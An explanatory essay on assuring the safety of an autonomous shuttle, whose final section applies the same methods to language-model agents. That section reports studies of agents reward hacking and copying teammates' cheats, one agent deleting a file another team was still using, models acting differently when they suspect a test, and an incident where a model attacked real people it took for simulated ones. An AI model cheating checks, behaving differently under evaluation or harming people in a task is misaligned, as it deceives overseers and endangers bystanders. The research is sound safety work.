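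A third group treats directed tests as one part of a wider argument. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use one language model to propose difficult scenarios and another to criticise them. They simulate the revised scenarios and group the results to identify weaknesses and what triggers them. The record goes into the safety case as evidence that developers looked for hazards and dealt with those they found.

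Supporters of the wider argument can answer the strict view by arguing that a series of random tests without failures is little evidence that anyone looked for rare hazards. They can also object to the statistical view because a rate covers only what the profile and the parameters describe. Design analysis can cover more, and it can also reduce the testing needed, as in the earlier example of a proof about the emergency brake.

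The weakness of the wider argument is that nobody knows how much confidence some of its strands justify. Suppose that before the search, the operator is 50% confident that the shuttle meets the stricter goal of one collision per million encounters. Suppose also that if the shuttle misses this goal, it has a fault that the search would find with 86% probability, the lower limit from the trial with planted faults. A search that finds nothing then raises the operator's confidence to 88%, and the conservative Bayesian method requires about 109,000 clean encounters instead of 327,000. But if the search is only half as likely to find real faults as planted ones, confidence rises to just 64%, and the method still requires about 265,000.

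The disagreement therefore arises partly because no one has measured how easily searches find real faults in systems like the shuttle. Until someone does, a search that finds no failures is weak grounds for running fewer random tests. The safety case should cite such a search as evidence of how thoroughly the developers looked for hazards, and use random and properly weighted tests to support the claim about the failure rate.

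### The two UN texts

The UN vehicle forum adopted two parallel regulations in June 2026 because its members work under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Twelve parties, including the US, China and the EU, voted for the global regulation on 24 June and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

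Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. That is later than the date reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which said the rules were expected to take effect in roughly a month.

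The global regulation has no direct force in national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and give notice of the reason if it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into its regulations, although the text may still influence American regulators and manufacturers.

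#### No numerical target

Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft of the global regulation, and the list of amendments for the June vote contains no collision rate. The general standard is a comparison with a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard. They could compare the vehicle with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine approaches, and no option is presumed better than the others.

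The shuttle operator would therefore have to justify the limit of 1 in 100,000 as well as show that the shuttle meets it. The operator could start from how often careful human drivers hit pedestrians on similar streets, but a town with few such collisions would have little data for that comparison.

The draft also combines two standards that give search results different weight. One provision states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If this is read literally, a single realistic collision caused by the shuttle would show a breach. But the draft's general aim is freedom from unreasonable risk, and judging that also requires knowing how often the collision would happen and how severe it would be.

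The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected to the absolute wording and asked the US regulator to use unreasonable risk as the standard in any rules of its own. The Alliance has an interest in looser rules, but it is right that some collisions are unavoidable. The wording could still allow for these if assessors read "cause" as excluding collisions the vehicle could not have prevented.

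#### Credible tests, but no fixed amount

Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and show that each test environment is credible. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires them to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. For the shuttle, these limitations should include the fixed braking figure, which does not account for worn tyres. ISO/PAS 34506 offers a common method for this kind of assessment.

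The Alliance complains that the credibility requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff but set no benchmark for sufficient validation. Manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough, which the Alliance says creates an infinite test space.

The complaint identifies a real gap, but requiring a minimum number of scenarios would be a poor way to fill it, because 2,000 tests from a search stuck on sprinting pedestrians support a very different claim from 2,000 random draws from the operational profile. A more useful rule would require manufacturers to state, before testing, the claim, how they will choose the tests and the confidence level.

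Approval authorities can also run confirmatory tests. A proposed explanation of Regulation 185, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, allows assessors to choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and to run them virtually if the simulator is suitable. Even 50 tests drawn at random from the profile, all passed, would support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 6%. Confirmatory tests are better suited to checking particular claims in the safety case, for example that the shuttle stops operating when rain begins.

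Regulators have not settled how to allow for simulator error in other UN regulations either. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the outstanding issues in talks about replacing those regulations' physical tests with virtual ones.

### Europe's rules and Eriksson's criticism

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has set approval rules for automated driving systems since 2022. According to its preamble, performance tests alone are not enough for such complex systems. Manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, and the regulation sets criteria for judging their validation results, particularly those from simulation.

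Unlike the UN draft, the EU text adopted in 2022 includes an indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the zero-failure rule, showing that a system meets this criterion with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles driving day and night.

The number also helps check the shuttle's limit. If the shuttle runs ten hours a day, it has 20 crossing encounters an hour, so the limit allows one collision every 5,000 hours. To stay within the EU's indicative criterion, no more than 1 in 2,000 of those collisions could be fatal. That is hard to achieve even at 25 km/h, which again suggests that the operator's limit is too lax.

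Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU's approach does not resolve the uncertainty before approval. The regulation restricts where a vehicle may drive, requires tests of the whole system's behaviour instead of the mechanisms of its parts, and relies on road tests and monitoring after sale. Eriksson says this removes the boundary between testing and use and makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

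The arithmetic supports the first part of this criticism, because no manufacturer can complete 30 million hours of driving before release. But some releases are riskier than others, even if uncertainty remains after approval. A regulator can limit the number of vehicles, require evidence before each expansion and publish the results. Better statistics cannot show whether the people on the street have accepted even that limited risk.

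Publication matters because outsiders can't check a safety argument they never see. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving in 2026 but withheld its reasons for judging the system safe. The authority described its testing as extensive and cited Tesla's commercial secrets. Despite its name, the system requires an attentive human driver, but a driverless vehicle's safety case could raise the same conflict. The Alliance has already asked for limits on how much manufacturers must disclose.

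### Britain's draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles that ministers use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on the draft, opened in June and, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, closed on 9 September. The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than the average driver's because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

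Ten principles describe the expected behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early and staying within the vehicle's design limits. One requires vehicles to improve road safety without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. For the shuttle, this could mean reporting the collision rate for slow walkers separately. In that example, the shuttle hit every slow walker in the failure region, but these collisions added only 3 per 100,000 encounters to the overall rate.

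The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it. It expects early deployments to be too small for statistically significant conclusions, and police collision records to be unreliable in some areas. It also points out that collision data arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to require proof of a low collision rate from early road data, but weaker reasons to have no target at all, since one could still guide simulation and later monitoring.

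In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology industry association ITS UK supports the principles but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Without them, two assessors could reach different decisions from the same shuttle results.

### Standards for building the argument

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component fault, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a slow pedestrian. Hodge and colleagues explain that the standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. A search that finds the slow-pedestrian scenarios moves them from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe, and a successful repair makes them known and safe. The standard also requires developers to validate the system in unknown scenarios. A longer list of known failures does not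 meet that requirement, because it doesn't show how much risk remains undiscovered.

ISO 34502 sets out a scenario-based process for evaluating automated driving, from identifying critical situations to judging the results. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the whole safety case. It lists the topics that the argument must address but does not set a required collision rate. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

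### Releasing the shuttle in stages

Road data eventually test the assumptions behind all the simulated results, but collecting them exposes people to the vehicle. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini analyse the common practice of starting with limited operation and expanding it after a period without accidents. They ask how likely an accident is in the next period of operation, rather than whether the vehicle has met its final target.

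The shuttle operator can calculate this with the kind of worst-case prior used earlier. Let $\theta$ be the confidence that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$. After $n$ clean encounters, the chance of at least one collision in the next $m$ is no higher than the largest value, over all $p > \varepsilon$, of

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^m\big] + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n\big[1-(1-p)^m\big]}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

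With 90% confidence in a failure probability of at most one in a million, the results are:

| Clean encounters so far | Next stage | Highest chance of a collision in that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 (one shuttle, 100 days) | 12% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 (one shuttle, 10 days) | 0.6% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 (one shuttle, 100 days) | 4.6% |
| 20,000 | 180,000 (five shuttles, 180 days) | 22% |

The practice is sound as long as each stage is small compared with the record before it. Most of the risk in the longest stage comes from the number of encounters, because even a shuttle with a failure probability of exactly one in a million per encounter would have a 16% chance of a collision over 180,000 encounters.

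The first stage is the hardest to justify because the operator has no driving record and must rely on the prior confidence of 90%, which simulation, track tests and design analysis have to support. A safety driver can reduce the danger, but the operator then has to work out which interventions prevented a collision. The calculation also requires later stages to resemble earlier ones. If the operator adds a route past a school, the clean record from the town centre does not automatically apply to it.

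### Checking the estimate against fleet data

Once the shuttles are running, the operator can compare their record with the simulated estimate. At a collision rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$, five shuttles with a total of 100,000 encounters in 100 days should have 0.4 collisions on average. The probability of three or more would be only 0.8%, so that many would be strong evidence against the estimate. It would be weaker evidence that the shuttle exceeds its limit, because a shuttle exactly at the limit would have three or more collisions 8% of the time. The operator should still stop the service and investigate, because the argument that justified the release would have failed.

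Large robotaxi fleets can support stronger comparisons. The British consultation cites research by Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The research reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

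These differences are large, and they come from real traffic rather than a simulator. They are good evidence that Waymo's vehicles caused less harm than typical human driving where they operated. But both studies used data from Waymo, and the comparison does not show that the cars would match careful and competent drivers in Britain. The mileage is also only about a fifth of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to support a claim about deaths.

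The shuttle operator can use Waymo's record mainly as evidence that a learned driving system can reach a low injury rate. The record provides almost no evidence about the shuttle's own rate, because the shuttle uses different software and sensors and drives on different streets.

### After a software update

Each result needs different treatment when the developers release version 1.1:

- **Found failures** remain useful as regression tests, which show only whether old faults have returned.
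- **A silent search** has to run again, preferably from new starting points, because the old search followed the weaknesses of the old version.
- **The coverage list** still applies, but the developers need new test results for its categories.
- **A surrogate's clearances** lapse until a new random audit.
- **The weighted estimate** can keep its profile and sampling distribution, but the operator has to simulate the outcomes again. That is quick for the 10,000 tests in region A but slow for the 1.57 million draws outside it, where an update could have created new failures.
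- **Road data** count only as far as the operator can justify the belief that version 1.1 is no worse than version 1.0.

Fleet mileage collected over several years may cover many software versions, so it is better evidence about a company's ability to release safe updates than about the safety of the latest version.

The Alliance warns that extensive documentation requirements could slow improvements to automated vehicles. Rerunning simulations automatically can reduce the delay, but track tests take longer to repeat. The 155 staged encounters remain valid after some updates, such as one that affects only passenger announcements. But if an update changes how the shuttle detects pedestrians, the simulator may miss different collisions than before, and the operator has to stage the encounters again.

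## Applying the same steps to language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing text and using tools, such as a command line or a database. Developers search for its failures much as they do for a vehicle's. A program runs the agent on a task in a simulated environment, scores how close the agent came to misbehaving, alters the task and tries again. As with vehicles, the search doesn't measure how often the failures it finds would occur in use.

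Suppose the shuttle operator uses an agent to maintain its booking database and worries that it might delete live bookings:

| | Shuttle | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Two speeds and a distance | A request, some files and a set of tools |
| Failure | Contact with a pedestrian | Deletion of live bookings |
| What the search alters | Three numbers | The wording of the request and the contents of the files |

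A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and usually draws each one at random from a probability distribution. The same request can therefore lead to different actions. If $\mu(x)$ is the chance that the agent fails on request $x$, and $p(x)$ is the share of such requests in use, the failure probability is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mu(x)$$

The formula has the same form as the one for flaky simulators, but both $p(x)$ and $\mu(x)$ are harder to estimate for an agent.

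### Small changes in wording

Making a pedestrian slightly faster usually changes the shuttle's smallest gap only slightly, but the effect of a small change in text is harder to predict. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, in all 20 games. After Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking, the model used the engine in none of five games.

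Five games are too few to show that the behaviour has become rare, since they show only that its rate is below 45%, with 95% confidence. But if the definition had made no difference, the chance of such a clean split would be about 1 in 53,000. A surrogate model that assumes similar scenarios have similar outcomes would predict poorly here. The oracle is also in doubt, because Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

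### No agreed operational profile

The shuttle operator can count crossings with a street camera, but there is no agreed distribution of the requests that agents will receive, and the mix changes as people find new uses for agents.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

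If those two rates held in use, the overall rate would be 4% when one agent in 20 had a cheating neighbour and 23% when half did. The zero-failure rule would not apply to such a network either, because one agent's cheating makes the next agent more likely to cheat.

### Earlier estimates of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs would make a language model produce a particular, rarely chosen token. The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the inputs were random. Wu and Hilton used two forms of importance sampling. One used gradients, which show how a change to the input would affect the output, to find inputs more likely to produce the token. The other used Markov chain Monte Carlo.

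These are the average errors on two small models, where lower is better:

| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Extrapolation from the model's internal activations | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Importance sampling with gradients | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Importance sampling with Markov chains | 3.3 | 3.2 |

On both models, importance sampling with gradients did better on Spanish text and importance sampling with Markov chains did better on hexadecimal text, so a tester with a new kind of input would have reason to try both. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work on random inputs.

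In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied how risk grows when a model receives far more queries than its developers tested. They estimated each tested query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolated from the highest probabilities using extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size.

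Such an extrapolation can take the following form. Let $p_m$ be the highest elicitation probability among $m$ tested queries, and give each query the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. If the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially at the top end, at a rate $a$, then the highest probability to expect among $n$ queries is given by

$$-\ln p_n = (-\ln p_m)\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/a}$$

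Suppose the highest probability is 1 in 1,000,000 among 100 requests to the booking agent and 1 in 100,000 among 1,000 requests. Each tenfold increase in requests then multiplies $-\ln p$ by five-sixths. At a million requests, the forecast for the highest probability is about 1.3 in 1,000, although no tested request came close. The forecast is sensitive to the data. If the highest probability among the 1,000 requests had been 2 in 100,000, the forecast would be about 5.5 in 1,000.

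The extrapolation assumes that the sample already reaches the extreme tail and that the tail keeps its shape. It also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues hope this holds for many risks and suggest taking test queries from past use or a small beta test. If one request in a million is of a different, much more dangerous type, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and testers cannot infer that the type exists from the tail of the ordinary requests.

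Jones and colleagues did not estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts or check how well each distribution fit, leaving both to later work. They also propose updating the forecast during deployment, when the developer can track the highest elicitation probability as it rises and compare it with the prediction.

### Iterative unalignment

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, fix the request and estimate $\mu$, the chance that the model's random choice of tokens ends in a specified event. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then use importance sampling to recover the original model's probability:

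1. The copy starts out identical to the original and writes a batch of outputs.
2. A training signal measures how strongly the copy leans towards the event. If the event is that a certain word appears, the signal is the average log-probability of that word across all positions. It gives useful feedback even when the word never appears.
3. A penalty measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's.
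4. The method adjusts the copy to raise the signal minus the penalty, then repeats the process with a new batch. It strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target and relaxes it when the size is above the target.
5. After the last round, the copy stays fixed and writes fresh outputs for the estimate. The outputs used in training don't count, which avoids adaptive bias.

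Each fresh output $y$ that contains the event counts with the weight

$$w(y) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{p(y_l \mid y_{<l})}{q(y_l \mid y_{<l})}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to token $y_l$ after the tokens before it. Suppose the original gives the three tokens of an output probabilities of 0.2, 0.001 and 0.5, while the copy gives them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5. The original would write this output once in 10,000 attempts and the copy once in 20, so the output counts as 0.002 of an event. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of fresh outputs.

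Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token. In the others, it was the appearance of several tokens, or of text that a simple classifier scored as profane.

They chose token events because the true probability is easy to check. At each position, the model outputs the probability that the token comes next. Summing these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over many outputs, gives an accurate reference value even if the token appears in none of them. Direct sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to measure a probability of one in a billion to within 10%.

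For single tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With only 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$ were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to show that an agent is just below a limit.

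An agent's failures would be harder to estimate because its work can run to many thousands of tokens, while the tests used outputs of at most 50. Each token adds another factor to the weight, so a few huge weights could dominate the estimate, as with long traffic simulations. The result also covers only one request, so the operator would still need a profile to combine results across requests. Because the method alters the model, an outside assessor would need access to the model's parameters to use it.

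### When the copy misses some trajectories

A trajectory is the whole sequence of tokens in one output, and many different trajectories can lead to the same event. The estimate is inaccurate if the copy makes some of these trajectories more common but not the rest.

Suppose the booking agent deletes live bookings once in 100 million runs of a certain request. In a tenth of these cases it issues a delete command, and in the other nine-tenths it restores an old backup over the live data. The operator trains the copy with a reward for delete commands. The copy then issues a delete command in half of its runs but restores the backup no more often than the original.

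After 10,000 runs of the copy, the estimate will almost certainly be close to 1 in a billion, a tenth of the true value. The chance that any of these runs restores the backup is about 1 in 11,000. If one did, its weight of about 1 would raise the estimate to 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times too high.

The effective sample size would not reveal this, just as it would not reveal a missed failure region on the road. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method. When they set the penalty too low, the copy concentrated on outputs that the training signal rewarded, and the estimates fell far below the true probabilities. The copy rarely produced the event when they set the penalty too high.

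The penalty can't restore trajectories that the training signal ignores, so the signal has to cover every important way of reaching the event. The signal can also reward harmless outputs, since these only waste samples. For the booking agent, rewarding any change to the live data would be better than rewarding delete commands, because both kinds of failure require such a change. But the operator has to know about the backups to see why this matters.

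### A cheating rate over 25 scenarios

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The score was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

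The scores are useful for comparing models, because every model faces the same scenarios. A score of 62.8% also shows that cheating is a common response to situations of this kind. But the average gives each scenario the same weight, while the rate in use depends on how often each situation arises. Two invented models show how much this can matter:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating in the tests | 20% of runs in one scenario | Every run in two scenarios |
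| Average over 25 scenarios | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Share of real tasks that resemble those scenarios | 10% | 0.1% |
| Cheating rate in use from those tasks | 2% | 0.1% |

Model A has the better score but cheats 20 times as often in use. The cheating behind a real average can be just as concentrated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an average cheating rate of about 10% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on another benchmark, with almost all of the cheating coming from two environments.

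Running the same scenarios more times would give a more precise estimate of each rate but no information about other tasks. Even if Gray Swan had drawn its 25 scenarios at random from real use and a model had never cheated in any of them, up to 11% of task types could still provoke cheating, at 95% confidence. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents a company from reweighting the scenarios to match its own tasks.

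Low scores also depend heavily on the oracle. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on people or other language models to recognise cheating, and that both can be unreliable. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheated would score 1.0%, worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%. Efroni instead builds known opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so a program can detect when an agent takes one.

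### When the model suspects a test

A vehicle's software can behave differently in a simulator because the images are unrealistic. A language model can also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour as a result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, discussed such changes on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

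Suppose the booking agent completes 1,000 test episodes without a failure, but in 960 of them the model considers whether it is being tested. The zero-failure rule puts the failure probability in the test at about 0.3% or less. If the operator can't assume that the model would behave the same way without that suspicion, only the other 40 episodes count as evidence, and the limit rises to about 7%. Even those 40 may not resemble real use, because the model may have had suspicions that it didn't express. As with simulator errors, importance sampling can't correct for this.

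However, a model can consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

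Other models change their behaviour when a task mentions a test. peralice added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single artificial task, but they suggest that a correction measured on one version of a model may not apply to the next.

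Anthropic's own audits link suspicion to behaviour more directly. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Without that, an assessor can't tell whether the audits make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

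UK AISI faced the same difficulty with two earlier Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in the institute's tests, but UK AISI noted that the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios, and it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues therefore also measured how well models can tell evaluation from deployment. A model that does no better than chance at this has no reliable basis for behaving differently in the two.

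Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the security test it was taking. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. The booking agent's failures therefore count against it even when it suspects it is being tested, though passing such tests is only weak evidence in its favour.

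OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between evaluations and real use. The shuttle operator could do the same by comparing the booking agent's test results with its logs from real requests. As with road collisions, the operator would learn about common errors from this comparison, but not about a failure that occurs once in 100 million runs.
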